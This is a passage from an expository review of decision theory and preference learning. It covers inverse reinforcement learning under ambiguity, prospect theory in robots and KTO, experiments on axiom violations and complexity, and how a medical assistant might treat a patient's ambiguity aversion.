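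Removing probabilities step by step was impractical here because a driver plans a reaction to every possible manoeuvre, but the learner sees only her reaction to the one that happens. Singh and colleagues instead estimated six cost weights and a minimum and maximum probability for each manoeuvre, and used the logit rule to allow for mistakes.

They compared this learner with one that assumed people minimise expected cost under the true probabilities. The table shows how much lower the new learner's prediction errors were. The averages are calculated from the ten individual results.

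| Prediction | Smallest improvement | Average | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the road | 2.6% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Sideways distance | −2.7% | 11.0% | 22.2% |
| Relative speed along the road | −0.3% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Relative sideways speed | −3.0% | 9.8% | 22.9% |

The improvement was largest for a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car. The learner inferred that this driver considered probabilities from about 0.5 to 0.85 that the leading car would slow down. For a driver who followed at about three car lengths, it inferred almost no ambiguity, and the two learners did about equally well.

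The choice of model also changed the inferred preferences. For one participant, the new learner inferred a weight of 0.64 on not falling too far behind and 0.07 on not getting dangerously close. The expected-cost learner inferred weights of 0.23 and 0.19, which imply that this driver cared much more about avoiding a collision, relative to keeping up, than the new learner's weights do.

These results don't show that the drivers followed maxmin, because the expected-cost learner had to use the true probabilities. The cautious driver's inferred range for slowing down doesn't include the true value of 0.3, so part of the improvement may come from allowing for mistaken beliefs. A fairer comparison would include a learner that estimates a single subjective prior for each driver.

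### Choosing informative situations

Many demonstrations give the learner no new information. For example, another gap of 22 metres in the same situation would only imply the same limit of 0.4. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the set inferred for one participant in the 2017 driving game still included almost every possible distribution.

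In Chen and colleagues' method, a robot driving the leading car can choose manoeuvres that are likely to reveal an unexplored limit of the person's set. The method predicts which limits the person's next action could reveal after each manoeuvre, and favours manoeuvres whose predicted limits differ most from those already found. In simulations with six randomly generated tasks and decision makers, this learner needed fewer demonstrations on average, and its results varied less between runs.

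Chen and colleagues also recorded people in a car-following task, but with manoeuvres drawn at fixed probabilities. They then checked whether their method would have favoured the manoeuvres that had proved informative. In the example they report, it would have given the informative manoeuvre a 42 per cent chance, the highest of the three. They did not compare the two methods on people, because participants tend to change their driving style between runs.

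Both versions of the learner assume that a person's set of probabilities stays fixed, but Chen and colleagues point out that people may revise it as they watch the other car. Choosing informative manoeuvres could make this problem worse, because a robot that brakes more often to learn about someone's beliefs also gives that person a reason to expect more braking.

### Learners with a single set of odds

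Cheng and colleagues use a related rule in their questions about known odds. It values an option by a weighted average of its mean payoff overall and its mean payoff in the worst cases. Suppose a person weights the two equally and counts the worst half of outcomes as the worst cases. Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem first offers her an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. The gamble pays $3,200 on average and $2,400 on average in its worst half, so she values it at $2,800 and takes the sure $3,000. When the chances are divided by four, the worst half of either option pays nothing. She then values the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 at $375 and the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 at $400, so she switches to the riskier option.

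This rule can therefore produce the common ratio effect with linear utility. But it never values a gamble above its average payoff, so unless utility is curved too, it can't explain why some people take risks for a small chance of a large prize. Cheng and colleagues tested their learner only in simulations.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different rule, in which people compare what they get with what they expected. Their model describes someone who learns the value of each action by trial and error. After each outcome she adjusts her estimate, and bad surprises can change it more than good ones. In a simple version, she multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. Her estimate z for an even chance of $100 settles where the two balance:

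(1 − κ)(100 − z) = (1 + κ)z, and so z = 50(1 − κ).

With κ = 0.4, Clara values the gamble at $30. A learner that uses this rule could therefore fit both of her bets on the café, but like the learner that assumed a curved utility function, it would mistake her dislike of unknown odds for a dislike of risk.

Ratliff and Mazumdar use prospect theory's reference point, its greater weight on losses, and its value function, which flattens as gains or losses grow. They mostly leave out probability weighting, which their model can represent only when an action has two possible outcomes. They demonstrated their learner on a simple grid navigation task and on a model of ride-sharing passengers that used a real company's prices and travel times. Singh and colleagues object that the researcher has to fix the form of the value function and the attitude to risk in advance.

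Their framework is also the closest of these learners to variational preferences. It uses convex risk measures, which penalise implausible distributions instead of excluding them, and one of its examples is the multiplier rule. But each action has a single probability distribution, so the rule reduces to expected utility here and can't produce Ellsberg's choices.

### Prospect theory in robots

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used a fuller version of prospect theory to help robots predict what people will do. Their model first transforms each reward R:

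v(R) = R^α for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^β for losses.

It then applies Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function to the probabilities, with one parameter for gains and another for losses, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Finally, it puts the resulting values into the logit rule. The model has six parameters, while the logit rule with expected reward has one.

In one study, 30 online participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for being late. In the low-risk version, the light had a 5 per cent chance of turning red, so accelerating had an expected cost of $25. If the late fine were $50, a driver who minimises expected cost would accelerate. But if both weighting parameters were 0.6 and the driver valued money linearly, the 5 per cent chance would count as about 15 per cent after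 rescaling. The ticket would then have a weighted cost of about $73, so the driver would stop.

Most participants stopped in the low-risk version, although accelerating was better on average. Kwon and colleagues report that their model explained the drivers' choices better than a model based on expected reward with logit errors. In a second study, people stacking cups alongside a robot arm finished faster when the robot used prospect theory, and they preferred working with that robot.

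Some of the improvement in fit is automatic, since the new model includes the old one as a special case. Kwon and colleagues gave the robot the reward for each outcome, so these studies tested how well the robot predicted behaviour, not whether it could learn what people value.

The driving study included ambiguity, because some questions didn't state the probability of a red light. However, the model assumes that the driver has a single probability in mind and distorts it in the usual way. A learner based on source theory could add a separate weighting function for such cases. It would need choices about several events to separate that function from each driver's beliefs about the light.

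### Prospect theory in language-model training

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and co-authors introduced in *KTO* (2024), borrows from prospect theory for a different purpose. It trains a language model on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairwise comparisons. For an answer y to a prompt x, it defines an implicit reward

r(x, y) = ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

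where π is the probability that the model gives the answer now and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The value of a desirable answer is

v(x, y) = λ·σ(b·[r(x, y) − z₀]),

where σ is the logistic function and b controls how quickly the value levels off. For an undesirable answer, the difference in the square brackets changes sign. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point on average, and λ can differ between desirable and undesirable answers. Training raises the average value.

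With λ = b = 1 and z₀ = 0, the value rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if the model becomes twice as likely to give a good answer. Another doubling raises it only to 0.80. This matches prospect theory's assumption that each additional gain matters less the further people are from their reference point. Different values of λ for good and bad answers correspond to loss aversion.

KTO leaves out probability weighting, and the people who label its data never choose between gambles. It doesn't estimate anyone's attitude to risk, because the developer sets the parameters. *KTO* reports results as good as or better than those of methods that use pairwise comparisons, and suggests that such training objectives work partly because they reflect human biases. The results show that the objective is useful, but its success could come from features unrelated to how people judge answers. For example, its formula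 levels off, which limits the influence of any single label and could help if some labels are wrong.

### Predicting choices without inferring preferences

Other researchers have tried to predict choices as accurately as possible, whatever the reasons behind them. A 2015 competition asked for models that could predict repeated choices between two gambles, under both risk and ambiguity, and reproduce 14 known biases. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016, *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*) entered a standard machine-learning method and gave it psychological features of each problem, such as those in the organisers' own model. It reproduced all 14 biases and beat every other entry based on machine learning.

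Many later predictors build on BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes it as a model in which people imagine a sample of possible outcomes, sometimes in a biased way, and also respond to expected values. Researchers can give BEAST's predictions to a machine-learning system as an input, or use BEAST to label thousands of artificial choices for training.

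*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) compared BEAST with four other models, including two versions of cumulative prospect theory. A machine-learning system whose only psychological input was BEAST's prediction had an "equivalent number of observations" of 16.75, meaning that it predicted the share of people choosing each gamble about as well as a survey of 17 people would. The paper recommends starting with a good psychological model when data are limited.

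That comparison provides little evidence about how well these systems predict choices under ambiguity. Only 28 of the 210 problems used to fit BEAST involved ambiguity, and all 48 problems used to test the models had known probabilities.

Centaur covers a much wider range of behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes Centaur's performance on a benchmark of human behaviour as remarkably good, but questions whether accurate predictions show that the model works the way human cognition does.

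Learners that make different assumptions about random error can also infer different preferences from the same choice probabilities. More accurate predictions don't show which preferences are correct, because the learners already make the same predictions about how often the person picks each option.

An accurate predictor could still help by predicting what the person would choose in situations they never faced. For example, its predictions for bets with known and unknown odds could show whether someone like Clara dislikes risk or ambiguity. It would have to be accurate for that individual, not only for a group.

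### Comparing the learners

The table includes only methods that infer preferences or use a theory of risky choice. The last two columns show whether the assumed rule can produce each pattern without random errors.

| Method | What it estimates | Data in its tests | Ellsberg's choices | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Set of priors and cost weights | One minute of driving per person for training | Yes | Yes, if known odds also get a set |
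| Cheng and colleagues | Costs, weight on the worst outcomes, patience | Simulated answers to designed questions | No | Yes |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Shape of the value function | Grid navigation and ride-sharing models | No | Yes |
| Kwon and colleagues | Six parameters, with rewards given | Survey of 30 people and a cup-stacking study | No | Yes |
| KTO | Language model's behaviour | Answers marked good or bad | No | No |

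Of the five learners, only the one that uses a set of priors can produce Ellsberg's choices. It can represent ambiguity seeking only by getting people's beliefs wrong. For instance, if someone prefers an unknown chance to a known 10 per cent chance, it would infer that they believe the unknown chance is higher. None of the five uses the smooth model or source theory, although each of these has described people's choices best in at least one comparison of models.

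### A new dataset of paid bets

*An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, August 2026) provides data that researchers could use to fit and compare such models. It contains 4,486 decisions, with 203 adult participant records from a laboratory experiment and 43 from an online one. In each task, participants stated the most they would stake to bet on a ball drawn from an urn, and in some tasks they also picked the winning colour. The urns' contents were known, partly known or completely unknown, and two tasks resembled Ellsberg's.

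A series of eight urns is especially useful for estimating sets of priors. Each urn holds between 5 and 12 balls, exactly one of which is red. Suppose the rest can be any of five other colours, and a person who considers those colours equally likely chooses a colour to bet on. With five balls, red has a 20 per cent chance and each other colour 16 per cent, so she should bet on red. With six balls, all the colours are equally likely, and with more than six she should bet on another colour.

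A maxmin chooser who considers every possible composition will always bet on red, because any other colour might be missing. An α-maxmin chooser with α = 0.85 will switch to another colour once there are eight balls. The number of balls at which someone switches therefore indicates how strongly they react to ambiguity, but it can't separate the effect of α from that of the size of the set of compositions they consider.

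The stakes are harder to interpret because participants had a reason to stake less than a bet was worth to them. For each bet, the experimenters selected about half of the participants, favouring those with higher stakes, and those selected paid what they had staked. Someone who staked exactly what the bet was worth to her would gain nothing by taking part. Kratochvíl and colleagues therefore describe the stakes as a proxy for what people would pay. Comparing one person's stakes on known and unknown urns would reduce this problem if she lowered both by a similar proportion.

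Each person made only about 14 decisions per session, too few to estimate a flexible model precisely for most individuals. But 15 of the online participants took part four times, making about 56 decisions each. Researchers could fit a model to these participants' early sessions and test it on the later ones, to check whether a person's attitude to ambiguity is stable enough for a learner to rely on.

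## Should a learner treat these choices as values or as mistakes?

A patient relies on a medical program that has learned her preferences from her earlier choices. Large trials show that treatment K works for 50 per cent of patients. Treatment U is new, and the few studies of it report success rates from 40 to 70 per cent. The treatments are otherwise alike, and the patient has usually avoided options with unknown odds.

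The assistant's designer has three options. The assistant could copy her ambiguity aversion and recommend K. It could treat the aversion as a mistake, settle on one estimate for U, such as 55 per cent, and recommend U. Or it could keep separate records of how much she values recovery, the odds the evidence supports and how she reacts to unknown odds. It would then ask her how much that reaction should count.

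A person's past choices cannot show whether they reflect a value or a bias, because either can produce the same behaviour. The learner's designer has to rely on arguments about what is reasonable and on evidence about what people think of their own choices once they understand them.

### Is it reasonable to dislike unknown odds?

Ellsberg thought Savage's axioms might leave out something important, so it would be rash to tell people who had considered the matter carefully that unease about their own estimates must not affect their decisions. He did not claim that the colleagues who broke the axioms were right to do so. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, describes Ellsberg and two other critics of the early 1960s as supporters of subjective probability who could not understand why Savage insisted on such a strict version of it.

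Savage kept his choices in Ellsberg's problem but not in Allais's, where he changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Gilboa and Marinacci argue in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian paradigm* that a single prior expresses knowledge well but ignorance badly. Suppose you have tossed one coin a thousand times and got about 500 heads, and have never tossed another. You might give heads a probability of one half for both coins, although you have evidence only for the first. A Bayesian can correctly reply that your beliefs about the two coins would change at different rates after further tosses, but this makes no difference to a single bet. Savage's axioms also require the couple with three conflicting websites to act on one figure for their risk, but don't determine which one. It may be more reasonable for the couple to admit that they don't know the risk than to invent a number.

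Gilboa also proposed a test of rationality in which people judge their own choices. As Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, people consider a choice irrational if they want to change it after learning which axiom it violates. If they keep it, they consider it rational, and the axiom may be the wrong standard for them.

### Changed plans and refused information

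The best-known case against ambiguity aversion is *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment*, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein published in 2009. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd.

Their argument applies to the maxmin chooser betting on Ellsberg's urn, who thinks the probability p of black is between 1/6 and 1/2. Suppose she bets on red or black, and wins $100 if the ball is either yellow or the colour she chose. Before the draw, she prefers to bet on black, because "black or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one half.

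Now suppose that she learns that the ball is not yellow and may change her bet. If she updates each of her priors, the probability of black becomes

p / (1/3 + p),

which ranges from 1/3 to 3/5. The probability of red ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so she switches to red. From the start, then, she has really been holding "red or yellow", the bet she considered worse. If she foresees this and has linear utility, she will pay up to about $17 not to find out whether the ball is yellow.

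She could avoid switching by reminding herself that black was part of a good plan. But then her choice between red and black depends on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow, which she knows it isn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion have several replies, each with a drawback. Siniscalchi models people who foresee that they will change their minds and plan around it. Refusing information lets them commit to a plan, like leaving a credit card at home. This makes the refusal understandable, but they still give up free information.

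Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) proposed ways of updating that preserve the original plan. In this example, the chooser could drop every prior in which black is less likely than red, and would then stay with black. Her beliefs after the news would depend on what she had planned to do.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) instead restricted the sets of priors so that plans and later choices never conflict. Here, the set would have to combine every possible probability of yellow with every possible probability of black given that the ball is not yellow. Some of these combinations give red a probability of only 0.2, although she knows it is one third. She would also value "black or yellow" at 0.444 and "red or yellow" at 0.5, so she would no longer choose "black or yellow", which is one of Ellsberg's two choices.

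The objection is weaker for an assistant than for a person acting alone, because a program can carry out a plan without reconsidering it. If the chooser tells the assistant in advance to bet on black, she keeps her two-thirds chance whatever she learns later. But an assistant that reapplied her maxmin rule at every step would switch to red, as she would.

### Is ambiguity aversion only suspicion?

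Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people in the laboratory misapply a habit that is useful in everyday life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may know more about them than you do, or be able to change them. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, likewise separates ambiguity from asymmetric information. The difference matters to a learner because distrust is a belief about the odds and should disappear when the source is trustworthy, whereas a dislike of ambiguity would remain.

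Fear of a rigged box does not fully explain why people avoid ambiguity. In the Dutch survey by Dimmock and colleagues, most people avoided the unknown box at even odds, although they could choose the winning colour, which removes any advantage in rigging the box.

Other evidence is more compatible with the idea that people avoid ambiguous bets because they suspect the experimenter of rigging them. Baillon and Placido's participants were on average neutral towards ambiguity when it came from the Dutch stock index, which nobody in the laboratory could control. But a stock index differs from an urn in other ways, such as familiarity. People might also be cautious out of habit, even when they suspect nothing in particular, and could abandon the habit if someone pointed this out.

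### What people do when they reconsider

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. They then showed each person an argument against his or her choices and asked for a new set of choices. The most common pattern of choices still violated the sure-thing principle.

Herweg and colleagues cite a later replication that meets modern standards. Its 147 participants each made 32 choices and were paid for one of them. Those who had violated the principle then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for his pattern.

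Both arguments persuaded people. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, while 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to Allais's choices. Total violations rose only from 60 to 61, but 50 of the 61 were in Allais's direction, whereas the two directions had been about equally common before the arguments. No group repeated the choices without reading an argument, so some of the switching may be ordinary inconsistency.

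Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's by asking people about the axioms first. Their main experiment, with 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, had three stages:

1. Participants saw six axioms as rules about coloured circles, which stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If that decision counted for payment, the rule picked their lottery.
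2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected to produce violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

Payment depended on one decision, which could come from any stage, and participants earned about $14 on average. The researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, to check whether people would accept any rule they were shown. For independence, 83 per cent accepted the axiom and 14 per cent accepted its opposite. Three quarters of those who accepted the axiom then violated it at least once.

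Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of conflicts across all six axioms, and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as corrected mistakes. The results for the independence axiom, including those from an online experiment with 500 people, are less clear. The table gives percentages of conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left everything as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
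|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

Online participants changed their choices to fit an absurd rule as often as they did to fit the independence axiom. The fact that 31 per cent moved towards independence is therefore weak evidence that they recognised a mistake. Participants with below-average scores on a reasoning test changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 and 17 per cent). Those with above-average scores changed their choices and dropped the axiom about equally often (27 and 30 per cent).

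In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, taking into account that each person contributed several observations. People revised their choices to fit an axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms. One was transitivity. The other requires someone who picks an option from a set of three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. Bayle and colleagues found no significant difference for independence, either in the laboratory or online. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of axioms that involve mixtures of lotteries, even when someone points them out. If so, people who leave a conflict unresolved could be confused rather than disagreeing with the axiom.

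Herweg and colleagues thought the original procedure favoured the axioms. Absurd alternative rules may have made the real axioms look better, and only people who had accepted an axiom could revise violations of it. They removed the absurd rules, let everyone revise everything and displayed lotteries so that people could see what they might regret. Their main analysis covered 237 participants in Bonn, who earned about €26 on average.

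They tested four axioms, including branch independence, a counterpart of Savage's P2 for known probabilities. Only 40 per cent of participants accepted branch independence at first, compared with 82 per cent in the Ohio experiment. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Across the four axioms, about 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Intentional violations were also significantly more common than mistakes for branch independence alone.

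This classification may overstate how deliberate people were. Someone who declined the rule at the start, violated it and then changed nothing because she was tired would count as violating it intentionally. Fatigue may also have affected the Ohio results. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

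All these experiments with real payments used known probabilities, so they are better evidence about the common ratio and common consequence effects than about ambiguity aversion. Even with known probabilities, some people correct their violations and others defend them, and the procedure affects how many do each.

### Are the anomalies caused by complexity?

If people misvalue lotteries because lotteries are hard to value, a learner has a stronger reason to correct their choices. Oprea (2024) tested this explanation in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, using riskless "mirrors" of lotteries. The mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 pays 10 per cent of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at more than $2.50 has made a mistake, since there is no risk to like or dislike.

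Participants nevertheless overvalued mirrors with small percentages and undervalued those with large ones, often as strongly as they did the lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also showed stronger anomalies with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that motivated theories such as prospect theory comes from mistakes caused by complexity.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on Oprea's paper, attribute the similarity to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of participants made errors on the comprehension questions, and these people often valued a clearly better option below a worse one. Random answers can look like probability weighting. Someone who names amounts at random between $0 and $25 averages $12.50, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. According to the revised comment, participants who probably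 understood the task valued mirrors correctly and lotteries in line with prospect theory.

In his response, Oprea objected that some of the criticisms refute claims that he had not made and that are not part of his evidence that complexity influences valuations. He also denied that his paper rejects prospect theory and replaces it with complexity. In a shorter reply, he pointed out that prospect theory has always been descriptive, and that researchers have long been ambivalent about what it describes.

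A later comment, *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms*, criticises the method for measuring values. In its test, 55 per cent of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes. The other participants' values for mirrors were much closer to the correct amounts.

The criticisms weaken the claim that complexity explains most probability weighting, but they do not show that weighting reflects what people value. Participants who understood the mirrors could still have misjudged the lotteries in some other way. Even so, a learner could use mirrors as a check. If a user misvalues a sure payment that is described like a lottery, her answers about lotteries in that format are poor evidence of her attitude to risk.

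Mirrors have known proportions, so these results do not directly concern ambiguity. In the stock-index experiment by Baillon and colleagues, time pressure increased insensitivity but not ambiguity aversion. This gives a designer a better reason to treat insensitivity as a limitation than to treat aversion as one.

### One patient, three assistants

An assistant that copies the patient's attitude needs an accurate estimate of it. If she follows maxmin and considers the whole range, 40 to 70 per cent, she values U as a 40 per cent chance and prefers K. If she follows α-maxmin over the same range, she prefers K only if α is above two thirds. At 0.56, the average in the American survey, she values U as a 53 per cent chance, and the assistant should recommend it. A modest error in measuring α can therefore reverse the recommendation.

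Copying can also prevent learning. Suppose the patient has migraines, her own chance of relief from U is between 40 and 70 per cent, and she expects 100 attacks. She could use U for the first 20 and continue with it only if it works more than half the time. Compared with always taking K, this plan relieves about three fewer attacks on average if U's true rate is 40 per cent, and about 19 more if it is 70 per cent. A maxmin assistant rejects the plan because it would do worse than K at the 40 per cent rate, so neither the assistant nor the patient finds out how well U works for her.

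An assistant that removes ambiguity aversion recommends U immediately and can switch to K if U does badly. Its recommendation depends on the 55 per cent estimate, which the evidence barely supports. If the true figure is 45 per cent, the patient would be better off with K. The assistant also overrules her even if she would still choose K after hearing every argument against it.

The third assistant tells her that K helps 50 patients in 100 and that U helps somewhere between 40 and 70, and asks why she prefers K. Her reason determines what it should change:

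- If she distrusts the studies because the manufacturer paid for them, the assistant should reconsider the evidence. With a range of 35 to 60 per cent, the midpoint is below 50, so K is better even for someone who doesn't mind ambiguity.
- If she thought that 40 per cent was the best estimate for U, she has made a mistake, and the assistant can correct it and ask again.
- If she understands the figures and would still rather not depend on a treatment with uncertain odds, the assistant should recommend K.

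In the replication of Slovic and Tversky's study, many people followed whichever argument they read, so an assistant that presents only one side when it asks about a choice may create the preference it reports. It should give the arguments for both sides and discuss the particular decision instead of asking the person to accept an abstract rule. It should also save such questions for important decisions, since people may stop thinking carefully if it asks too often.

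For the migraines, the assistant could ask about the whole plan instead of a single attack. A patient who would refuse U for one attack might accept it for the whole plan, risking a likely loss of three in the worst case for a chance to gain 19.
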